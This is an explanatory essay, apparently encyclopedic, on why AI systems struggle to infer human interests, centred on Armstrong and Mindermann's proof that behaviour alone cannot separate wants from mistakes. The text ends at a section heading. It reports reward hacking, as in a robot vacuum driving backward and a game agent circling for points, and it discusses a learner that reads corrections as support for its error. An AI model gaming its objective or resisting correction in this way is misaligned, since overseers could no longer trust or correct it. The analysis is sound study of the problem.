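# Whether AI systems can understand human interests as people do, and why that understanding is hard to specify

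## What it means to grasp another person's interests

Grasping another person's interests means being able to judge what would make that person's life go better for them, whether or not they want it or would choose it. Adults do this for friends, children and strangers many times a day, usually within seconds and usually in agreement with one another. Nobody has written down how they do it. This became a practical problem once engineers began building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that act on people's behalf, because someone has to tell such a system what that involves or get it to learn. Researchers call the wider problem of getting the goals and behaviour of AI systems to match what people want, or what is good for them, AI alignment.

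An everyday case shows how much goes into such a judgement. A man has driven to a friend's house for dinner, left his car keys in a bowl by the door and drunk most of two bottles of wine. At midnight he asks for the keys, which the host has put in her pocket. He insists, more and more loudly, that he is fine, and then that it is his car. Anyone watching knows what he is asking for and that he wants to be home in bed. They can tell that he sincerely but wrongly believes he can drive, and that part of his anger is embarrassment in front of the other guests. They know that he would side with the host if he were sober, and that having the keys back would be bad for him. They would quickly judge otherwise if he had drunk only one glass, if the keys were to his house, or if his wife were driving.

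### What a machine could aim at

Everyday speech has only loose words for the things the onlooker knows about the man, because they usually occur together. Iason Gabriel (2020) separates them in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* by listing six targets that designers could align an AI system with. Suppose a household robot is holding the keys.

| Target | What the robot tries to do | What happens to the keys |
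|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the man tells it to do | It hands them over |
| Expressed intentions | What he means by what he says | It hands them over, or calls a taxi if it takes his aim to be getting home |
| Revealed preferences | What his behaviour shows he prefers | It hands them over, if he has usually driven home after drinking |
| Informed preferences | What he would want if he were rational and informed | It keeps them, unless his sober self would also take the risk |
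| Interest or well-being | What is best for him, objectively speaking | It keeps them |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, by the standards of a person or a society | It weighs the danger to other road users and his right to run his own life |

An instruction is the request as worded, and an intention is what the person means to bring about by it. Hardly anyone in the field wants a machine that follows wording to the letter. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. Gabriel thinks that to understand intentions, a system may need a complete model of human language, along with the culture and institutions that give words their implied meaning. Even if a system understands an intention perfectly, the intention can still rest on a mistake. For example, a man may intend to drive because he has misjudged how drunk he is.

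A preference is a ranking of one option above another, which a person can state or an observer can infer from choices. Choices are a poor guide to what is good for someone, though they are easy to observe and welfare economists have long studied them. People choose things that harm them, through ignorance or addiction or because they give too much weight to the near future. They have preferences about how other people should live, some of them malicious. People who have had little get used to it and stop wanting more. An observer can also learn very little from choices about what people want in situations they rarely meet, such as emergencies, and any one pattern of behaviour fits many different sets of wants. Some critics reject preferences as a target altogether, yet a lot of working AI has relied on them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of a system that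 treats a click on a link as a sign of what the user wants, when the user may have got nothing out of clicking.

Informed preferences solve part of this problem. Most people at the party would defend the host by saying that the man would thank her if he were sober. But someone has to decide which parts of his present state to correct for. That is easy to decide for the wine, but harder for his impatience or a lifelong taste for risk. Information alone also doesn't determine a person's goals. Gabriel cites the philosopher David Hume, who held that a person could know all the facts, reason flawlessly about means, and still have any goal, including self-harm.

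A person's interest is what makes their life go better, whatever they want. A drunk man may want to drive, for example, but it is in his interest for someone to keep his keys from him. Nobody can observe interests directly, but Gabriel thinks that people disagree about them less than one might expect, since most accept a core that includes health, security, shelter, education, autonomy and relationships. Values are beliefs about what is good or bad and what people ought to promote, and they cover more than one person's good. Stealing may be in someone's interest and still be wrong. If the drunk man's car were so solid that only cyclists stood to get hurt, the main reason to keep his keys from him would be their safety rather than his own interest.

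Gabriel favours values, because moral principles can combine a person's directions with limits on those directions and can settle conflicts between people. He admits that somebody then has to choose the principles. As a rough boundary, he also holds that an AI system should not damage people's interests, whatever else it does. A system built to his design would therefore still need to identify people's interests.

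### What is good for a person

Philosophers discuss a person's interests in terms of well-being, which Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) defines as what is intrinsically good for someone, in contrast to things like wealth that are good only for what they bring. Well-being also differs from moral goodness. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, giving money to charity may be morally good, and good for the people who receive it, but it may or may not be good for the giver. Theories of well-being usually fall into three families.

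Hedonists hold that a person's interests consist in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the best-known of them, measured pleasures by how long they last and how intense they are. On his view, life as a contented, barely sentient oyster would be better to have than eighty full human years if it lasted long enough. Many people do not accept that any length would be enough.

Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want. The simplest version counts only present desires, and it fails in the case of a boy who holds a gun to his own head and wants to pull the trigger to get back at his mother for not letting him go to a nightclub. He would obviously be better off putting the gun down. Desire theorists have responded by counting desires over a whole life, and then by counting only those the person would have if fully informed. But even a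 fully informed person could have strange desires. John Rawls imagines a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above everything to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this is the best life for her.

Objective list theorists hold that some things other than pleasure and satisfied desire, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people. Critics find this elitist because it seems to imply that something can benefit a person who neither enjoys it nor wants it. One reply is a hybrid theory, which holds that the items on the list benefit a person only when that person enjoys or wants them.

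All three theories can disagree about Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person whatever experiences they most value, for life, without their knowing that none of it was real. A hedonist has to count this as a very good life. For a desire theorist, it depends on what the person wants. Someone who wants to write a great novel gets only the experience of writing one, while someone who understands the offer and wants it anyway gets what he wants. A list theorist can say that both are badly off, because neither has real friends or has achieved anything. Hedonists reply that people who chase pleasure directly tend to miss it, so believing that other things matter may be useful even if it is false.

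None of this affects the case of the car keys. A crash would cause the man pain, wreck most of what he wants from his life, and deprive him of things that belong on any list of what is good for people. An onlooker can get the case right without a theory, so the lack of an agreed theory cannot be the whole reason the judgement is hard to write down. A theory also wouldn't settle what the host may do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that a person can have very demanding views about what is good for people and still oppose all interference in their lives, so the host can judge that a third dessert is bad for her guest and still pass him the plate.

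### Reading a mind and sharing a feeling

Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and feelings to others, and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. The term goes back to David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who asked in 1978 whether a chimpanzee had it. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* (Langley et al., 2022) describes the classic test for children. Sally leaves the room, Anne moves an object while Sally is away, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. By about age four, children typically understand that Sally will look where the object used to be, which means they can predict what she will do from a belief they know is false.

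There are two main accounts of how people grasp another person's interests. According to the "theory-theory", they apply rules or weigh probabilities, much as a scientist would. According to simulation theory, they imagine themselves in the other person's place and consider what they would think or want. Langley and colleagues liken the theory-theory to "cold", unemotional thinking and simulation to "hot", emotional thinking, but add that people mix the two in practice.

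Empathy researchers draw a related distinction between cognitive empathy, which is working out what someone feels, and affective empathy, which is feeling some of it oneself. A con artist needs cognitive empathy and is better off without the affective kind, whereas a toddler who cries because another child is crying has affective empathy but little of the cognitive kind. The host can tell that her guest feels humiliated, but if she also shares the humiliation, she may give him the keys just to make the feeling stop.

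So someone can have either kind of empathy and still not grasp another person's interests. Someone who read the man's mind perfectly at midnight would learn that he believes he can drive, wants to, and feels insulted. They would not learn that his belief is false or that his wish to drive should be overruled. The onlooker works out both from what she knows about alcohol, roads, and what matters to him on other days.

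### Why nobody can simply write the rules down

Engineers usually direct a machine by giving it an objective, a score that the machine or its training process works to increase. When the score applies to situations and actions, they call it a reward function. Specification means stating a goal precisely enough for a machine to pursue it as intended, and it easily goes wrong. *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Quanta Magazine, describes a programmer who wanted his robot vacuum to stop bumping into furniture. He rewarded speed and penalised hits on the front bumper, and the robot started driving backward. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which Gabriel mentions, a program trained to maximise its score circled, collecting points, and never finished the race. Researchers use the term reward hacking for scoring well on a measure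 without doing what the measure was meant to track. A party robot that lost points for every guest hurt while driving could lock everybody in. If it lost points for complaints instead, it would give the man his keys.

A better rule is hard to write because the people who would have to write it don't know how they themselves grasp another person's interests. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," wrote the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) in *Tacit Knowing*. He could ride a bicycle, but that did not mean he could say how he kept his balance. The economist David Autor (2014) applied this idea to computers in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*. A conventional programmer has to understand every step of a task before a machine can carry it out, but nobody knows the steps for many things that people do without effort, such as cracking an egg on the edge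 of a bowl or identifying a bird's species from a glimpse. Autor puts judgement and common sense in this group, unlike arithmetic and logic, which people invented and whose rules they can write down.

In a closely related observation, now called Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec noted in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. He argued that perception and movement feel easy, however complicated they are, because they have had up to a billion years to evolve, while abstract thought feels hard because it is new. If the same is true of reading other people, the onlooker may need a lot of complex mental processing to understand the drunk guest, even though it feels easy.

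Arvind Narayanan objects in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested the paradox. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices, so the remaining tasks are bound to suggest that what is easy for people is hard for computers, and vice versa. He also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning (training many-layered networks on examples) suddenly improved object recognition around 2012. Narayanan's criticism weakens the paradox as a way to predict what will be hard for AI, but it doesn't undermine Polanyi's more modest point that people can do things they cannot explain. The vision example even supports that point, since people still cannot say how they recognise a face, and it shows that machines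 can learn an ability that nobody can write down.

Language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots, learn in this way. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes them as neural networks trained to mimic human language. A neural network is a very large mathematical function whose numbers engineers adjust, using enormous amounts of text, until the model is good at predicting how a passage continues. Human writing is full of people judging what is good for one another, so a model might learn a good deal about drunk guests without anyone setting out to teach it. *Jagged Intelligence* also stresses that the resulting abilities are uneven, with excellent results on some problems and surprising failures on similar ones. A model's right answer about the car keys is therefore weak evidence that it will answer correctly about the house keys.

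Value learning, the more deliberate approach, covers any method by which a machine infers what people want or value, so that programmers don't have to specify it. In the best-known version, inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. In the original formulation, which Gabriel quotes, the observed behaviour is "optimal", meaning that people are already doing the best they can by their own wants. A learner that assumed this of the dinner guest would conclude that he wants to drive drunk. To conclude anything else, it would have to distinguish his mistakes from his wants, and a later proof established that this cannot be done from behaviour alone. Gabriel adds that designers still have to decide whose behaviour the machine should learn from.

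### Three separate questions

Whether AI systems can understand human interests as people do is three separate questions, and answering yes to one does not answer the others.

A taxi firm's software might forecast quite accurately how many guests will drive themselves home on a Friday night, yet have no information about whether they should.

One test of whether an AI system grasps a person's interests is whether it sorts their behaviour into wants and mistakes as people do. When a drunk man says "I want to go home" and "I'm fine to drive", an onlooker takes the first remark as what he wants and the second as an error, probably before he has finished the sentence. A machine could predict both remarks word for word without making that distinction.

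A person can understand someone else's interests without acting to protect them. A thief at a party may see as clearly as the host does that a guest is in no state to look after himself, and offer to drive the guest home in order to steal his car.

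## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what someone wants

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented the first methods for inferring a reward function from behaviour. This approach works well in some settings. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps project that used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The project improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24 percent.

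Most drivers are fairly good at choosing a route that suits them, but a drunk guest who asks for his keys is choosing badly. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that no amount of observation is enough to separate such a person's wants from his mistakes.

### Ambiguities researchers already knew about

More than one reward function can explain the same behaviour, even when the person is perfectly rational. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with noticing this in 1998. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, classified the causes, some of which are harmless. A person who cared about nothing could do anything, so a reward function that gives every outcome the same score fits whatever an observer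 sees. Changing the scale of the scores also makes no difference to behaviour, so scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four outcomes lead to the same choices as scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

The ambiguity of behaviour matters more when the observer has seen too little of it. A man who drives to work along the river may like the view, or he may just be taking the shortest road. If the city closed that road for a week, or he moved to another town, his new route would depend on which explanation is true. Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can set up any environment needs only a small number of experiments to learn as much about a rational agent's reward function as anyone could.

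Economists have run into the same problem. Rawat and Rust point out that an analyst can always set the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. Under the standard model of choice, this reward function fits the data perfectly, but it usually isn't the true one. An analyst can also add a reward when a traveller enters each town and subtract it, adjusted for delay, when he leaves. These amounts cancel out over the journey, so the best route stays the same. If the roads change, however, the adjusted function can predict the wrong route. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) includes a theorem that behaviour in one environment identifies the reward function only up to adjustments of this kind. Cao and colleagues proved that observing the person in two sufficiently different environments identifies it up to a constant.

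All these results depend on the assumption that the person chooses well, or errs only in ways that the researcher has specified in advance.

### One cake, four explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner. The planner is whatever process turns those wants into behaviour, including the person's skill, ignorance, biases and bad habits. Together, the reward function and planner produce a policy, which describes what the person does in every situation. An observer sees only the policy and has to find a decomposition, a way of splitting it back into a reward function and a planner.

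Suppose a woman on a diet eats lunch every day at a café that offers cake or salad, and she always takes the cake. At least four different combinations of what she wants and how she makes choices would explain her behaviour.

| Explanation | Score for cake | Score for salad | How she chooses | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes cake and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher score | Bring her cake |
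| She hates cake and always chooses the worst | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower score | Bring her salad, and reverse her other choices too |
| She wants nothing and acts by habit | 0 | 0 | Takes the cake whatever the scores | Nothing, as she wants no outcome more than another |
| She wants to be healthy but is tempted | 0 | 1 | Adds 2 to the score of anything sugary, then takes the higher | Keep cake out of sight, and leave most other choices to her |

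All four explanations predict that she will eat cake tomorrow, and asking her would not show which is correct. If she says she wishes she had taken the salad, that fits the fourth explanation, but it also fits the others. She may love cake and want to sound disciplined, she may be bad at choosing both her words and her lunch, or she may complain about cake out of habit. Her policy already covers everything she would say to any question and everything she would do if the café ran out of cake, so an observer who knows the whole policy can learn nothing more by watching or questioning her.

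The second explanation predicts everything she does, which is all that observation can check, even though it sounds absurd when applied to the rest of her life. For example, she looks both ways before crossing the road, so the explanation implies that she wants a car to hit her and keeps failing to arrange it.

### Any wants fit any behaviour

A planner *p* and a reward function *R* are compatible with a policy *π* if *p*(*R*) = *π*, meaning that a person with those wants and that way of pursuing them would behave exactly as observed. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner compatible with them.

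The proof takes one line: let *p* be the planner that ignores the reward function and always returns *π*.

They call the proof trivial, but it means that behaviour rules out no reward function unless the observer assumes something about the planner. A statistician would have the same problem. To calculate how likely the woman's lunches are if she wants to be healthy, he first needs to know how likely she is to have each possible planner, and he can't learn that from her lunches. Watching her in more cafés doesn't help either, although more observation did help with the man on the river road.

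Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption. In their version, behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought". The comparison is a little loose, since most people would say that what a woman wants is a fact about her. It fits better if the "ought" is how she should have chosen. Calling her lunch a mistake means judging that, given what she wants, she should have taken the salad, and no record of her lunches contains that judgement. An observer also needs it to work out her interests, at least if they depend on what she wants when she isn't making a mistake.

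### How much a wrong guess can cost

A helper might hope to find a cautious policy that does reasonably well whatever the woman wants. How well such a policy does can be measured by its regret, which is the value it loses compared with the best policy available. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which is about agents whose reward signal may be faulty. Whatever policy *π* the helper follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the greatest regret possible:

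max over *R* of Reg(*π*, *R*) ≥ ½ × max over *π′* and *R* of Reg(*π′*, *R*)

The bound holds because every reward function *R* has an opposite, −*R*. Suppose the most a helper can achieve under *R* is *M*, the least is *m*, and this helper achieves *v*. If *R* is the true reward function, the helper loses *M* − *v*. If −*R* is the true one, the best possible score is −*m* and the helper gets −*v*, so it loses *v* − *m*. The two losses add up to *M* − *m*, which is what the worst policy would lose, so at least one of them is at least half of that. Choosing the *R* with the largest gap between *M* and *m* gives the bound.

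Suppose the woman's score is either 1 for cake and −1 for salad, or the reverse. A helper who brings cake every day loses nothing in the first case and 2 points per lunch in the second. A helper who alternates between them loses 1 point per lunch on average in both cases, and no other menu guarantees a smaller loss. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a similar example with two states, only one of which has value. The best policy moves back and forth between them and loses half the attainable value, whichever state has it.

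The bound is about the worst case. A helper with sensible guesses may do very well, but behaviour alone can't guarantee it. A helper that commits fully to one guess also risks more than half of the possible loss, because it suffers all of it if the opposite is true. Switching to another guess is no safer. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, a robot has reason to distrust the reward it gets for showering. It could bake cakes instead, but the cake reward might be the faulty one.

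### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists face a similar problem all the time. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of measurements, so scientists prefer simple ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. Most impossibility results like the first theorem no longer apply once a learner favours simple hypotheses, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this one still does.

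Simplicity here means description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A million repetitions of the word "cake" have a short description because a one-line program can print them. A million random digits usually have no description much shorter than the digits themselves. A person's policy is somewhere in between. Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program for the woman's entire policy is a billion bits long.

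Any compatible planner and reward function already contain the policy, because applying one to the other produces it. That step takes very little code, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than a billion bits. Armstrong and Mindermann then build three pairs directly from the policy:

- **Indifferent:** the reward function is zero everywhere, and the planner returns the policy whatever the reward function is. The woman wants nothing and does what she does.
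- **Greedy:** the reward function gives 1 to whatever the policy does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate score. She wants exactly what she does, including every stubbed toe.
- **Anti-greedy:** the reward function gives −1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and the planner takes the lowest score. She hates everything she does and always picks what she hates.

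These three pairs are called degenerate. In each, one half holds the whole policy and the other half is trivial. Describing a pair takes the policy plus a few lines of code, which might be a billion bits plus a few hundred. A learner that looks for the shortest explanation therefore has no strong reason to prefer anything else, even though all three pairs are useless to a helper.

A fourth construction works on any explanation, including the right one. The negative of a planner, −*p*, flips the sign of whatever reward function it receives and then does what *p* would do. If *p*(*R*) = *π*, then −*p* applied to −*R* also gives *π*, because the two minus signs cancel. If the right account of the woman is that she wants to be healthy and gives in to sugar, the sign-flipped account is that she wants to be ill, gets her own wants backwards, and pursues the reversed wants with all her usual weaknesses.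 This account is just as detailed as the right one and only a minus sign or two longer, but a helper who believed it would do her as much harm as possible.

### What is proved and what is only argued

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the degenerate pairs are among the shortest compatible pairs, and that every pair has a sign-flipped twin of about the same length. Both results assume a programming language in which the simple steps above take little code. They conjecture, but did not prove, that the explanation people would find reasonable is longer than the degenerate ones, and they give several arguments for this.

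One argument is that a reasonable explanation has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full decomposition would have to get effects like this right for every product and every person. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, since in two of them the woman never makes a mistake and in the third she is equally wrong every time.

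This shows that the reasonable explanation is long, but not that any other is shorter, since anything that reproduces human behaviour will be long. Brains may produce behaviour by applying something like planning to something like wants. If so, the shortest program for the policy might do the same, and the reasonable pair would be as short as any, with the degenerate pairs a few lines longer.

Their second argument avoids this problem because it concerns information that isn't in the policy. People disagree about what is rational. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, participants disagreed about the rational choice in a gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. So someone who knew the woman's whole policy would still have to make many more choices to arrive at one particular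 decomposition. This is good evidence that the extra information exists, but nobody has measured how many bits it would take.

They also point out that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer wants from behaviour. But physics also went without simple laws for most of its history. The simplicity argument as a whole faces a similar objection, because a physical "law" stating that exactly the events that happen will happen, starting from nothing, is degenerate in the same way, and physicists have not abandoned Occam's razor because of it. However, physicists mostly need correct predictions, and they can often run an experiment to find out what would happen in other conditions. A helper that already predicts the woman perfectly still has to decide which of her choices to support and which to correct.

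Even if the conjecture is false, the sign-flipped explanation is still a problem, because the proof does not show that the right explanation is shorter. Small differences in length can matter. Under the usual weighting, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely at the start. A programmer could describe human wants with a list of pains and a planner that keeps the total low, and that program might be very short. A learner that mistook the list for a reward function would conclude that people want pain and are bad at getting it.

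### How far the result extends

Description length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation of human behaviour is the single character "0", which would make it the shortest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this, and add that no one has settled what makes a language reasonable. But the designer would already have to know the correct explanation. In ordinary languages, "take the highest score" is a short loop and a minus sign is one character.

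Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help much. A measure that also counts running time doesn't rule out the indifferent pair, which runs the policy only once. The greedy pair has to run the whole policy again for every action it considers, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that it and the anti-greedy pair also survive if the planner can read the reward function's code. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails too, because each degenerate pair has one half that is as simple as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann are less certain about measures in general. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's later version of the argument, also warns that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He considers it suggestive but not conclusive about the simplicity penalties that engineers use to train real systems.

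The proof assumes perfect knowledge of the policy, which no observer has. This assumption makes the result stronger, because an observer who sees less can't rule out more. Unlike the observer in the proof, real learners have to predict choices they have never seen. Ideas such as wants and temptations may help them do this, and a learner could pick up those ideas while learning to predict. But its predictions would be just as accurate if it had every want reversed, so it can't use accuracy to check that it has them the right way round.

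The theorems are much less informative about learners that also receive labelled examples, which are choices someone has marked as good or mistaken. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that a few labels might rule out a lot, giving the example of picking up a knife in his kitchen and making a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. Anyone who accepts that he wanted the sandwich can reject every explanation on which he wanted to be stabbed. Armstrong replied that particular reward functions are easy to reject, but that a great many wrong ones are simpler than the right one, and excluding them all would amount to writing out the right one by hand. The commenter objected that a single example excludes whole families of reward functions, and that a learner might generalise from a data set of reasonable size. The proof doesn't settle this dispute, because it shows that some information must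 come from outside the behaviour but not how much.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to supply it. The method learns from several imperfect people, none of whom has to be close to optimal if there is enough variety in what they do. But for each person, someone has to declare in advance how far from optimal that person could be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Declaring 0 for the woman in the café would mean that she wants cake at least as much as salad. Declaring 1 would rule out nothing, and her lunches can't show which number is right.

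### Looking inside the agent

Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so an observer who could read a person's brain would know more than one who knew only how the person behaves. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, though he has been betting as if he does. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a big pot, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. In this hand the two goals are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, her code might reveal which goal she had, because one version would estimate her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour.

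But that works only if a variable called "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. Brains don't have labelled variables, and anyone who labels the parts of a brain is making the same kind of assumption that behaviour couldn't justify.

Armstrong has a simpler example in which even knowing a machine's full algorithm isn't enough to tell what it wants. The machine repeatedly presses the first of two buttons. Whenever someone outside presses a third button, X, the machine switches to pressing the other one. It might want the first button pressed, in which case X works like forced brain surgery. It might want the second button pressed, so that X frees it from an obligation. Or X might change which button it enjoys pressing, in which case it is always perfectly rational. All three readings fit the same code, but whether pressing X does the machine a favour depends on which one is right.

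People know far less than this about one another, yet most would still say that the woman on a diet is tempted by cake. The first theorem applies to them too, so they must rely on something besides behaviour and a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a normative assumption. It concerns what counts as a want or a mistake, and observation alone can't supply it. In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong distinguishes viewing people to predict them from viewing them to find out what they want, and he thinks people share built-in mental machinery for the second.

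## The view that people share built-in machinery for reading one another

When a man goes red in the face, shouts at someone and hits him, practically everyone watching will say that he is angry. Most people also agree that drink makes a person worse at carrying out long-term plans, and that someone who confides an intimate secret trusts the listener. Armstrong gives these examples in *Humans interpreting humans* and points out that the people described would usually say the same about themselves. Yet he and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone is compatible with any set of wants, and the onlookers have not examined anyone's brain.

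If observation can't produce this agreement, it must come from something the onlookers bring with them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share normative assumptions, since people so often agree about when someone is being irrational. Armstrong traces these assumptions to evolution. Natural selection is "lazy", he writes, so people all judge one another with much the same mental equipment, which is largely what they use to judge themselves. That is why two onlookers tend to agree about the angry man, and why he tends to agree with them.

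The argument supports the claim that people share assumptions more strongly than the claim that they are born with them. Portuguese speakers agree about what Portuguese sentences mean, though they all had to learn the language. Armstrong himself says that these judgements vary between cultures and individuals, and even within one person. Studies of infants give more direct evidence about whether the assumptions are innate than agreement among adults does.

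Armstrong turns the agreement into a rule a machine could use. If H and G are both human, then G's model of H's preferences and rationality is evidence about H's actual preferences and rationality. This is a normative assumption, but anyone who accepts it has a reason to reject the sign-flipped account of the woman in the café, because nobody who met her would think she wants to be ill and keeps failing at it.

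People rely on such assumptions without noticing. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker game, Alice might be calling Bob's bet to win money or to lose to him. Her response when he flirts, or what she tells her closest friends, could reveal which, but Armstrong argues in *Figuring out what Alice wants* that these clues work only for someone who already expects Alice to be a fairly ordinary human being. An agent could love Bob and still behave, in every situation, exactly as a money-loving Alice would, though it wouldn't resemble any person. Researchers rely on the same expectation when they adjust a formal model of an irrational agent until it seems human. Armstrong doesn't object to this, provided they admit that they are projecting their own judgement onto the model.

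### Preferences as a stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described several stances an observer can take towards an object. In the physical stance, the observer treats it as matter that obeys physical laws, which works well for planets. In the intentional stance, the observer treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act accordingly. This works well for AlphaZero, a program that plays the board game Go.

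In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong adds a preference stance, which an observer takes to find out what would satisfy an object rather than what it will do. The observer assumes the object wants things but doesn't assume it is good at pursuing them.

Understanding and prediction seem to go together, since people who know what a friend wants can usually better predict what he will do. Armstrong thinks this link depends on the observer. People's goals, the goals they endorse on reflection and their expectations of how others behave all evolved together, so they use the same machinery for understanding and prediction. The Norse explained lightning by saying that Thor was angry. That seems simple to people because they have built-in machinery for imagining anger, but a full description of an angry mind would be far longer than the laws of electromagnetism. Similarly, "she wants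 to be healthy but cake tempts her" is simple for a person but complicated for an agent that has to build the idea of temptation from nothing. Such an agent might find it simpler to suppose that people are perfectly rational and that whatever they do is exactly what they want.

Armstrong therefore holds that an AI with all the world's video feeds and all of social science could predict people perfectly, manipulate them at will, and still conclude, without being wrong, that they are fully rational.

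A commenter called Veedrac says that he prefers a happy and meaningful life to one of pure agony, and that anyone who denies this is mistaken about the world. The numbers used to represent a preference may be arbitrary, but so is a temperature scale. Even if a thermometer gave hotter water lower numbers, some things would still be hotter than others. So finding many mathematical models of what a person wants doesn't prove that wanting is a matter of interpretation.

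Armstrong answers that a generic outside observer would not describe people as having any specific set of preferences. He thinks it is enough that people have preferences as judged by their own empathy and self-reflection. Veedrac then asks whether the same would be true of a superintelligent observer who understood conscious experience completely.

His question shows that the temperature comparison needs an independent check. A physicist who suspects that a thermometer runs backwards can put two objects in contact and see which way heat flows, which shows which is hotter without relying on the thermometer. Behaviour offers no such check on wants, but experience might. An observer who could tell that burns hurt would have good reason to reject the theory that people seek burns and keep failing to get burned. The observer would still have to assume that people generally want to avoid what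 hurts, but few would object to that. The assumption helps less with the woman in the café, who enjoys both cake and being well, because knowing how each feels doesn't tell an observer which of her choices is the mistake.

### The alien who trusts shouting

Armstrong also imagines an intelligent, well-meaning alien who comes to study people. She notices that what they say changes depending on whether they are in public or in private, and whether they are calm or upset. Among her own kind, sincere speech is public and emotional, so she assumes the same of humans and treats calm private talk as mere convention.

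She finds plenty of support for this. People praise the powerful in public and mock them in private. They also act subserviently towards them, which fits the praise better than the mockery, so she decides that the mockery must be a bonding ritual. When someone calmly writes that strong emotion is authentic, she takes this as an accidental admission of the truth. Public outbursts contradict one another, but she has theories to explain that, and by her standards the contradictions in private talk are worse.

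Suppose some people try to correct her. They take her aside and explain the matter calmly, and she agrees, because that is polite in a conversation that doesn't count. They may take a long time to realise that they have failed. Next they try shouting the correction in public, but other people shout the opposite, and the speeches sound odd because the speakers planned them in private. So she adds a rule that public outbursts are insincere when they express conclusions people reached calmly. This rule is quite accurate, since the outbursts are staged, but it makes her harder to correct.

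Commenters suggested several solutions, including finding a fact that people have a motive to lie about and seeing whether their public or private statements about it are more often true. This would work for facts that can be checked, such as who took the money, but it would not directly show which of two statements about a person's wants is sincere. Armstrong replies that the psychologists who design such tests already have the human theory of mind that the alien lacks.

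Another commenter would infer what people want from how they use scarce resources such as energy, and ignore what they say. Armstrong objects that the alien would see people pass up countless chances to make money and conclude that they don't want to be rich. The commenter replies that ants like sugar even though they don't all head for a spill ten miles away, so a good model has to include what the agent knows. Armstrong agrees, but says the alien must then also tell not knowing apart from not caring and from being unable to plan, and each distinction needs further assumptions.

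The most awkward objection for Armstrong came from a reader who asked him to forget the alien and convince a fellow human that calm private speech is closer to people's real values. The reader didn't accept this, because some people use excitement to express what they would otherwise hold back. If people disagree about this, their shared machinery doesn't settle the question, and the alien has only taken one side too far. Armstrong does say that the true picture is much more nuanced than his story.

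Armstrong's story shows that a learner can be intelligent, attentive and kind, and still treat every correction as further evidence for its mistake. Since he wrote the story himself, it can't show how often a real learner would get stuck like this. He doesn't know whether a few key assumptions would prevent it, with observation supplying the rest, or whether the learner would need many subtle ones.

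### Seeing minds in the weather and missing them in people

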